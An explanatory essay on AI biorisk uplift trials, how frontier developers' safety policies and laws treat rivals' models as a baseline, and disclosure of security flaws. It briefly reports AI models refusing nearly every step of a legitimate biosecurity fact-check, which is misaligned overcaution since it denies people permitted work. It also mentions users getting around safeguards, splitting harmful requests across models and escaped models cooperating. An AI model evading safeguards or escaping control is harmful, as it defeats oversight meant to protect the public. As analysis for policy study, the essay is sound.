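The tasks are only stand-ins for an attack. Active Site made the work easier than a real attack by giving everyone a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. It also made the work harder by limiting participants to four hours a day over eight weeks and not letting them ask another person for help or study at home. METR says it doesn't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI would do in practice.

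The same caution applies to results that sound alarming. Participants in Anthropic's trial wrote much better plans with Claude Opus 4, but the Active Site trial suggests that a plan that scores well can still fail in the laboratory. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's trial tested written plans, while Active Site's tested laboratory work.

### Beginners and experts

Most trials have tested beginners, partly because they are numerous and partly because they are easier to recruit. But someone who already knows biology starts much closer to success and may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. In OpenAI's trial, the experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students'. Some of that difference may come from the models they used, because the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time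 trying to get around its safeguards.

Anthropic has since tested biologists with PhDs on written tasks. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans fell short of being fully workable. (A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.)

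Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether AI helps experts in a physical laboratory. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and the work could produce dangerous knowledge.

The attempts at misuse that companies have noticed also involve skilled people. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the five cases in Anthropic's September misuse report. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic linked the cases to state actors who routinely get around its access controls, and said the cases weren't evidence of an imminent threat.

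Beginners may be rarer in such reports partly because a model can refuse their questions before there is a case worth reporting. Even so, a trial in which undergraduates gain little gives almost no evidence about how much AI would help a state laboratory. Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within three years. The experts thought the main threat was that AI would help less skilled actors and states, although the Active Site trial found no clear gain for beginners on its core tasks.

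### How developers use the evidence

A company can act on evidence like this before it is conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters that block a narrow range of biological information, although it had not concluded that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's reason, which was that clearly ruling out the risk "is not possible".

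If a company adds safeguards only after a trial finds significant uplift, the burden of proof falls on those who want safeguards, and a trial too small to detect the uplift favours release. If the company instead adds safeguards unless a trial can rule out a worrying level of uplift, a small trial favours caution, and the company has a reason to pay for a larger one.

The uplift trial was one of many tests, and the others gave mixed results. Anthropic's system card for the model reports that the model answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts did, well below the 27 that would have caused concern. It beat the expert average of 22.1% on a virology benchmark, but an older model had too, so the test no longer distinguished between them. In another test, no model could design DNA that would both work and get past the screening of orders. Researchers had found the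 same trade-off with redesigned proteins.

The two models Anthropic released that day scored differently on a test of longer virology tasks. On the first task, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.55. Anthropic considered Sonnet 4's score low enough and applied the stricter safeguards only to Opus 4. These cut-offs are judgements about what a score might mean in the real world, and they can't be confirmed from the score itself.

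Safeguards also hinder people with good reasons to ask about biology. When Turner used AI agents to check the facts in the review of biosecurity research, nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner went back to checking by hand. A company that relies on caution alone will hinder such work even where the risk turns out to be small, so better trials could help honest scientists as well as protect the public.

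METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, testing several models at once, and using the results to check whether quicker benchmarks can be trusted between trials. It also wants companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows the need, because the filters take months to develop. The plan depends on companies being able to correct mistakes after release. If a company learns from an October trial that the model it released in July was too helpful, it can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it can't do anything about copies that people have already downloaded.

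## Compared with what, and may other developers' models count?

Nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so those copies still exist when the next developer decides whether to release its own. If they answer dangerous questions, that developer can argue that releasing a similar model adds no risk. The argument works only if the baseline includes other developers' models, and some people who accept marginal risk as a measure for other purposes doubt that it should.

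### Four answers for one model

Suppose an amateur with only the internet has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon. The best AI models of 2023 would raise that to 2%. A company's last model raised it to 4%, and its new one would raise it to 5%. A rival already sells a model that also raises it to 5%.

| Baseline | Amateur's chance without the new model | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 4 points |
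| AI models of 2023 | 2% | 3 points |
| The company's last model | 4% | 1 point |
| The rival's model | 5% | Nothing |

All four answers are correct, so a company that doesn't name its baseline could report whichever it likes. Williams and colleagues also list human performance as a possible baseline. That baseline is good for tracking what models can do, but a model that is worse than an expert can still help someone who doesn't know any experts.

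Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds of baseline. A *pre-AI* baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023, while a *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently say which kind they used.

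Even the baseline "with current AI" is ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it might include the company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. A company that counts its own can excuse the risk of a new model by pointing to one it has already released.

### Ten small steps

Suppose a company won't release a model that adds more than 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of some catastrophe. It releases ten models, and each raises the risk 1 point above where the previous one left it. Every release passes, but after the tenth the risk is 10 points higher than before the first. If the company had measured each model against the risk before its first release, the third would have counted as adding 3 points and failed.

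This can happen without anyone cheating. The ten models could come from ten companies, each of which looked at what was on the market and truthfully reported adding 1 point. A company could also cheat by splitting a 6-point increase, which would fail the test, into three releases that add 2 points each and all pass.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, called this "risk creep" in a June 2025 report. Ziosi and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice its water getting hotter.

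A limit written as a percentage of the present risk makes the problem worse, because it lets each developer add more risk as the total rises. If each release may add 10%, it may add a tenth of a point when the risk is 1 point, but a whole point when the risk is 10. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

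A fixed baseline has faults of its own. Measured from the start, the tenth model is counted as adding all 10 points of risk, even though the risk would still be 9 if the company withheld it. Adding up all ten models' scores gives 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points, when the real increase is 10. The Frontier Model Forum also objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer who keeps to an old standard may fall behind less careful ones.

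Fixed baselines are also getting harder to test. Researchers running an uplift trial in 2026 can stop participants from using chatbots, but they can't easily give them the internet of 2021, because many web pages and search results now contain AI-written text.

A developer needs a fixed baseline to tell whether total risk has become unacceptable, and a moving one to tell how much a single release would change it. Alaga and Chen want companies to say which baseline they are using, to be more open about what drives the risk, and to be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes too high. Being ready to reduce it is the hardest of these for one company, because most of the risk may come from models it doesn't control.

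### Two baselines in one policy

Most leading developers have a written policy that names dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model with those abilities needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the wording. Together with the accounts by the Frontier Model Forum and Williams and colleagues, it shows how much the baselines varied in 2025:

| Developer, 2025 policy | Baseline for judging whether a model is dangerous | What a rival's model could change |
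|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 (for biological and chemical threats) | The safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Anthropic | AI models of 2023 | The safeguards Anthropic requires |
| Google DeepMind | No generative AI (for biological and similar weapons) | How well Google guards the model against theft |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other leading models | Whether the model counts as a critical risk at all |
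| Microsoft | Current tools, including downloadable models | The overall risk assessment |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |

OpenAI and Anthropic used a fixed baseline to decide whether a model was dangerous, but allowed one that changed over time to affect their response. OpenAI could therefore classify a model as dangerous because it outperformed the tools of 2021, then release it with weaker safeguards because a rival's model had also reached the danger threshold.

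To relax its safeguards, OpenAI required itself to confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a model without comparable safeguards, and to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they were stronger.

The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it doesn't stop everyone's standards from falling. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 51% and still keep its promise. If the rival then dropped to 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41%. The only other limit is the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

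In February 2025, Google said it might lower its security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that hadn't demonstrably contributed to severe risks. By September, its wording instead compared the model with publicly available models that had weaker security, and no longer required any sign that those models were harmless.

Under Meta's policy, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival each build a model that would let a terrorist carry out the same attack. Because the terrorist could use either one, neither is necessary for the attack, so neither would be critical under Meta's definition. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

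### Judging a rival from outside

Before a company can use such a clause, it has to work out what the other developer's model can do, which is difficult even for its own models. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. In November 2026 it had similar trouble with a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model hadn't met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. METR had already judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.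 METR had extensive private data, which a competitor wouldn't have.

The rival's safeguards are even harder to judge. An outsider can test whether a model refuses a question, but can't see whether the company then reviews the account and bans the user. Williams and colleagues point out that companies keep some safeguards secret, and that different training methods can protect equally well.

A company can overestimate the rival's model or underestimate the rival's safeguards. Both mistakes are especially dangerous because they lead the company to relax its own precautions, and a company that would save money by doing so has a reason to make them.

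### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a broader exception. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but said it might lower them if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

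Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic won't commit to following the industry list on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

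This gives up a lot, because earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Williams and colleagues wrote their analysis, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replies in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the commitment was never as binding as it looked. The company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar promises.

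For known biological and chemical weapons, though, the new policy is stricter than the old one. Under the 2025 clause, Anthropic could have lowered its protections. It now says it plans to maintain or improve its present ones whatever other developers do.

The new policy also makes it harder to rely on marginal risk quietly. Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI across the industry poses a high risk and goes ahead partly because its rivals would pose that risk anyway. It then has to explain:

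- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how the comparison affected its decision;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy need to approve it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

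Three further promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses its AI research threshold, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection. If one of them adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to copy it. None of these promises covers a race against careless rivals, which the 2025 clause addressed.

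Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework after its model Astra neared a critical level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the framework on 1 September, when it judged that Astra had reached that level and required stronger safeguards.

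Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of frontier training run. The ideal is a *safety case*, a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is under control, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Pointing out that another developer's training run is dangerous does little to help a company show that its own is safe.

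### A release decided by comparison

OpenAI had already used other developers' models as a baseline in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. Because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, OpenAI tried before the release to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. It trained the model further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges.

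The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained model without any such retraining. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it, and said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

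The second comparison was deliberately hard on gpt-oss, because OpenAI's researchers retrained it to be dangerous but tested the other developers' models as released. The first comparison also gave the decision a fixed standard that didn't depend on those other models. If every open model had been above the "High" level, gpt-oss could have failed while adding no risk beyond theirs.

But gpt-oss then became one of the existing open models that the next developer could use as a baseline. The ten-release example shows the danger of this kind of slight increase.

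### Would the total stay the same?

If a company relaxes its safeguards because of a rival's model, misuse stays the same only if attackers know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together (Section 1). Any of these conditions can fail even if the models are equally capable.

Suppose a company's famous chatbot has safeguards and a rival's equally capable model has none. 100 people want help with an attack, and an unprotected model would give each a 2% chance of success. Only 40 of them know that the rival's model is unprotected. The other 60 try the famous chatbot and give up when it refuses, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.8. If the company drops its safeguards, all 100 get help and the expected number rises to 2. The company would miss this increase if it compared only what the two models can do, because the increase comes from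 how many people use each one.

Skilled attackers probably follow the news about AI models and would be among the 40, so the awareness condition looks reasonable for them. However, OpenAI has promised to announce any relaxation. The public needs that information to hold the company to account, but the announcement would also tell everybody else, including other attackers, that a capable, poorly protected model is available.

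Switching is usually easy, according to Williams and colleagues, but moving from a closed model to an open one can be difficult because the user may need powerful hardware and the skill to set the model up. This barrier is lower when a hosting company runs the open model and lets people use it through a website. The barrier matters most for beginners, who are also the least likely to succeed without help.

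The condition about using models together is the weakest. Suppose an attack has two stages. Model A gives an attacker a 50% chance of getting through the first stage and a 10% chance of getting through the second, while model B gives 10% and 50%. Either model alone gives a 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% chance of success, so the two would score the same on a test of the whole attack. But if A is already unprotected, removing B's safeguards raises the attacker's chance from 5% to 25%, because he can use A for the first stage and B for the second.

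Attackers can also combine models of different strengths. A capable model may refuse a harmful request but help with parts that look innocent, and a weaker model without safeguards can do the rest. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones and others on combining models that are each safe on their own.

The argument is even worse for harms that nobody intends. If a chatbot's bad medical advice seriously injures one user in a million each year, a careless company with 10 million users causes about 10 injuries a year. A second company that copies it and has 50 million users causes about 50 more, because its users are different people who weren't affected by the first company's carelessness.

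The risk of losing control over an AI system can add up in the same way. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control. If a second model has the same chance and the two are independent, the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second model adds less risk if both companies use similar methods and their models share a hidden flaw. But two escaped models might work together, which could be worse than two separate failures.

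The clause is easiest to defend when the attackers are skilled and the rival's model is well known, easy to use, and at least as good at every stage of the attack. These conditions fit some cases of cybercrime better than a beginner's biology question.

### The railway version

Comparing a new danger with existing ones is much older than AI. Transport regulators in Europe use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

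Suppose railways with the best current signalling have four deaths a year. A new system has to do at least as well, and if it reduces deaths to three, the next has to match three. Each improvement therefore makes the baseline stricter. The AI clauses instead compare a developer with a rival whose protection is weaker, so the baseline becomes looser when a rival's protection gets worse.

New railway signalling also usually replaces the old, so the total risk doesn't rise if the new system is no more dangerous. But a new AI model is added to those already on the market, so two equally dangerous models can do more harm than one, even though the second would satisfy a rule modelled on GAMAB.

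Williams and colleagues can't imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find a closer parallel to the AI argument in biosecurity, where people may consider the added risk low if one more laboratory works with a virus that many others already have. But those laboratories work under strict rules, while AI developers mostly don't.

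### What the law counts

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in one incident of certain kinds.

California's definition leaves out risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A *foundation model* is a large, general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots. A developer can therefore use a textbook or a website as the baseline, but not a rival's chatbot.

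The exclusion covers information, and a model can do more than repeat information. For example, a chatbot can work out from a photograph why somebody's experiment failed, and no textbook contains that answer. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when someone posts a rival chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, because the website isn't a foundation model but the information came from one.

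SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from taking rivals' models into account elsewhere in its framework. If the framework allows the developer to relax its safeguards when a rival is careless, doing so could comply with the framework.

New York's RAISE Act addressed the problem with a causation test. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, harm done by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it. The person's conduct also had to be a foreseeable result of those activities, and one that reasonable design or security measures could have prevented. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

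A "substantial factor" doesn't have to be the only thing that could have caused the harm, so a developer couldn't defend itself simply by saying that the attacker might have used another model. The condition about prevention gave it a better argument, because it could say that no safeguard of its own would have stopped an attacker who could use other models.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, allows comparison with other developers' models for one purpose. Signatories have to protect their models from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Stealing an exempt model is close to a dominated route, because few thieves would bother to steal a model worse than one they can get for free. But a model that is weaker overall could still be better at one dangerous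 task.

Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the code allows the same comparison for other safeguards. The code does require developers to define risk levels by what a model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached, and a rival's release doesn't change what a developer's own model can do.

### "Everyone else is doing it"

Some critics reject this use of marginal risk altogether. Suppose a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and its director learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Most people would think the other laboratory's carelessness doesn't excuse hers.

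The arithmetic supports them and is the same as for the two AI models that might escape control. If the laboratories' risks are independent, her laboratory adds 0.99 points to the monthly chance of a pandemic, almost exactly what it would add if the other laboratory didn't exist.

Other people's recklessness greatly reduces the risk one person adds only when the risks are so large that they overlap. This happened with the three AI developers in section 1, where the third added less than 3 percentage points to a chance of catastrophe that was already about 86%. So pointing to others' recklessness excuses almost nothing when the total risk is low, and excuses the most when the total is so high that nobody should be taking part.

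The overlap can make a harm overdetermined. Derek Parfit discussed a simple case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

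Williams and colleagues give a legal example. A man works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to give him a fatal cancer. Each company can say that its failure to protect him changed nothing, because the other four exposed him to more than enough. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every company liable. When several defendants contributed to the harm, these courts set aside the usual test of whether it would have happened *but for* the defendant's conduct.

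The man survives only if at least four of the five mines protect him. Protection by the first three achieves nothing and the fourth saves his life, much as repairing one of a shed's two bad doors achieves nothing until the second is repaired. Parfit looked for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Any four mines form such a group here, so every mine belongs to one.

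An AI company that relaxed its safeguards might be in a worse legal position than the mines. Williams and colleagues point out that the company would already have recognised the risk and protected people from it, so it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. They offer this as a possibility, not a full legal analysis.

Small increases raise a different moral problem. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village, each taking one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. A developer that adds 1 point and stays within its own 2-point limit could be doing the same thing.

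### When a safeguard changes nothing

The argument for the clauses is that a safeguard must do some good to justify its drawbacks. Filters block some honest users along with attackers, and OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. If every attacker a safeguard stops then succeeds with another model, the safeguard burdens honest users without protecting anyone.

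Parfit's principle doesn't fully answer this. Suppose the owner of one asbestos mine could buy masks but knows that the other four owners never will. The man will fall ill whatever she does, so the masks wouldn't be useful, even though she shares the blame for his illness. She might help him more by spending the money on his medical care, or on a campaign to make all five mines buy masks.

The defence therefore holds for a particular safeguard that makes no difference, but it doesn't show that the company may release the model. If the company finds that no filter would help, it could also decide not to release the model.

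Safeguards may also bring the company benefits that the comparison leaves out. Williams and colleagues mention customer trust, readiness for future regulation, and protection of the company's reputation if something goes wrong. These benefits might offset part of the safeguards' cost even where the effect on attackers is small.

A more important objection is that the defence treats other developers' behaviour as fixed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Each company could then be right about its rivals even though they had all created the danger together.

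The way out depends on what the companies want. If each would rather race even when the others hold back, promises won't be enough, and somebody has to enforce a limit. But if the danger is large enough, each company might prefer to hold back as long as it could trust the others to do the same. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if all of them have strong safety measures makes sense in that situation, because it gives the others a reason to believe their restraint won't be wasted.

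Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company's influence can also reduce the risk from the whole industry. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a safeguard that stops no attackers today could still reduce risk by leading other companies to adopt it.

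The man who gives this account has an obvious interest in believing it, and he admits that a leading company also speeds up the race. A critic could reply that the harm from the extra competition outweighs the benefit of the good example. Comparing two models on a test can't settle that disagreement.

Anthropic tested the argument at greater expense at the end of November, when it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If its rivals carry on as before, Anthropic will have lost sales and done little to reduce the total risk. If they slow down too, a calculation that assumed their plans were fixed would have left out most of the pause's effect.

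## Should a new attack be published while older ones still work?

A researcher who publishes an attack can't take it back, whereas a company that pauses a release can resume it later. That is a reason for caution even if criminals already have an easier way to do the same damage. People who find flaws in software have argued for decades about whether to tell everyone at once, and most now tell some people before others.

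### Telling the maker first

*Coordinated disclosure* means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, who confirms it and writes a fix. On an agreed date, the maker releases the fix and the finder publishes. The silence before that date is called an *embargo*.

An embargo can be short. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the finder or an affected organisation can ask them to wait up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. They agree to wait only to allow time to organise testing and a large rollout.

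A developer has little reason to hurry a fix if it expects the person who found the flaw to stay silent. Many people who find flaws therefore set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish even if the flaw isn't fixed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' repairs.

### What each side learns

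Publication informs attackers and defenders at the same time, so its effect on total harm is a difference:

effect of publishing = harm attackers add with what they learn − harm defenders prevent with what they learn

Publishing an attack helps a group only if it tells them something they didn't already know. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and colleges use. Locksmiths complained that he was helping burglars, although some people in the trade had known about the weakness for years. If burglars also knew, they learned little from his article, and most owners of those buildings, who didn't know, had more to learn from it.

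When attackers have easier methods, publishing a new attack is less dangerous, but repairing the flaw is also less urgent. As long as thieves prefer a warehouse's weak side door, neither publishing an article about the front lock nor replacing that lock changes the number of thefts. A researcher who defends his article on these grounds can't also demand an emergency repair, unless he can point to victims whom the easier method doesn't reach.

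Researchers can often publish a new attack while older ones still work. Suppose 1,000 warehouses have the same front lock, and 900 of them also have a weak side door. An article on how to defeat the lock changes nothing at those 900 for now. The decision to publish depends on the 100 warehouses with solid steel side doors, and on how soon the other owners repair theirs.

### When silence does less harm

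Publishing the attack can be a mistake even if the owners of all 100 secure warehouses eventually replace their locks. *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 paper by the security engineer Eric Rescorla, gives the conditions under which this is true.

He imagined a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If she discloses it, the maker releases a fix, but criminals attack everyone who is slow to install it, at a total cost of C_pub. If she keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, it costs nothing. If a criminal finds it, he and his friends exploit it in secret, at a cost of C_priv. Eventually somebody notices, and the public attacks follow anyway. Disclosure lowers the expected harm only if

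p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that a criminal finds the flaw independently.

Suppose publishing the technique would lead to 200 thefts from the secure warehouses before their owners replaced the locks. A thief who discovered it himself would tell only a few friends, and they would steal 50 televisions before anyone noticed. The locksmith should then publish only if p is above 200 ÷ 250, or 80%.

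Most of Rescorla's simplifications strengthened the case for disclosure. For example, he assumed that anyone who found the flaw again would be a criminal, when it might be another honest researcher. He also doubted that finding flaws made software much safer. His data couldn't rule out that people would keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years. If a program has that many flaws, repairing one does little good.

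However, his result depends heavily on how fast a fix spreads. In 2004, many machines stayed vulnerable for months. If the owners could replace their locks almost overnight, so that thieves stole only 20 televisions in the meantime, the threshold would fall from 80% to 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. Browsers and phones now install many fixes automatically. Large business systems often can't, because an update that breaks something could stop the business.

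The other number that matters is p. One reader objected that, in his experience, people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that this was an open question that hadn't been studied enough.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

In 2017, two teams published estimates of how often different people independently discover the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that this had happened with 12.7% of the flaws in its data. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android, Google's phone operating system. For both, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

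The other estimate, from Ablon and Bogart's RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, was lower. They studied *zero-days*, which are flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. CyberScoop reports their finding that outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year and only 40% after 14 years.

The teams studied different sets of flaws. Herr and colleagues looked at flaws that people had reported so that they could be fixed. Many researchers examine the same popular program, often soon after a new version appears, so duplicate reports are likely. RAND's data came from a private group that had kept about 200 flaws secret and built working exploits for them. Flaws that are still secret after several years tend to be hard for other people to find.

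RAND also would have had no record if another secret group, such as a foreign intelligence agency, had found the same flaw and kept it secret. The 5.7% is therefore better evidence about how often a flaw becomes publicly known than about how often a second attacker already has it. Herr and colleagues' data has a similar gap, because criminals don't report the flaws they find to Google.

The difference matters most to governments, which sometimes keep flaws for spying. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency held, and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That figure can be no more reliable than the estimate of the agency's stockpile, which is secret.

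A low rediscovery rate can support secrecy in two ways. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, the slides for a joint talk by Ablon, Herr and colleagues, notes that flaws might be so plentiful that fixing one gives only modest protection, or so hard to find that others probably won't find this one. But the slides add that even a small chance of rediscovery may be too much. That could be true of a flaw in the software that runs a hospital.

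### AI tools find the same bugs

Language models have made duplicate reports much more common, at least for the bugs they find easily. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. About two years earlier, his team received two or three reports a week. By spring it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, two people using slightly different tools reported the same bug, which he said had never happened before.

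Other developers saw the same thing. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had more than one report, while the invalid reports were each wrong in a different way.

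In May the Linux kernel's developers changed their advice. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, told anyone who had found a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers often found such bugs on the same day. Finders were still told to share the code that triggers the bug only with the developers, in private. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*.

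These are developers' impressions of a few projects, so we can't measure AI's effect by subtracting the 2017 rates from them. They also cover only people who reported what they found. But criminals can use the same tools, so p has probably risen a good deal for flaws that an ordinary model can find.

Rescorla's inequality shows how much this could matter. Disclosure lowers the expected harm if C_priv is more than (1 − p) ÷ p times as large as C_pub:

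| Chance that a criminal finds the flaw | How much costlier secret attacks must be than public ones |
|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND, one year) | 16.5 times |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 6.9 times |
| 33% (roughly Bagnall's estimate) | 2 times |
| 90% (invented) | 0.11 times |

None of the three measured rates is the chance that a criminal finds the flaw during the software's life, so the table shows only how much the answer depends on that chance. Keeping quiet is usually better if the chance is 5.7%, but mostly gives criminals extra time if it is 90%.

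A high rate of rediscovery also makes long embargoes less useful. At RAND's rate, the chance that somebody else discovers a flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.5%. At 10% a week, that chance is about 75%, compared with 10% for a one-week embargo.

Bagnall argued for keeping some coordination. Once a maker releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong, and language models make it easier to turn that comparison into an attack. If five companies distribute the same program, the first to release the fix exposes the customers of the other four. So it matters more than before that all five release it together, even if the flaw can no longer be kept secret for long.

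### Does finding more flaws prevent attacks?

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners, made it possible to test Rescorla's doubt. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American firms that received the model early with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't get it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them.

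The share of these flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If attackers exploit 14 of a firm's 1,000 flaws one year and 14 of its 2,500 the next, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.56%, even though the firm's customers have suffered as many kinds of attack as before.

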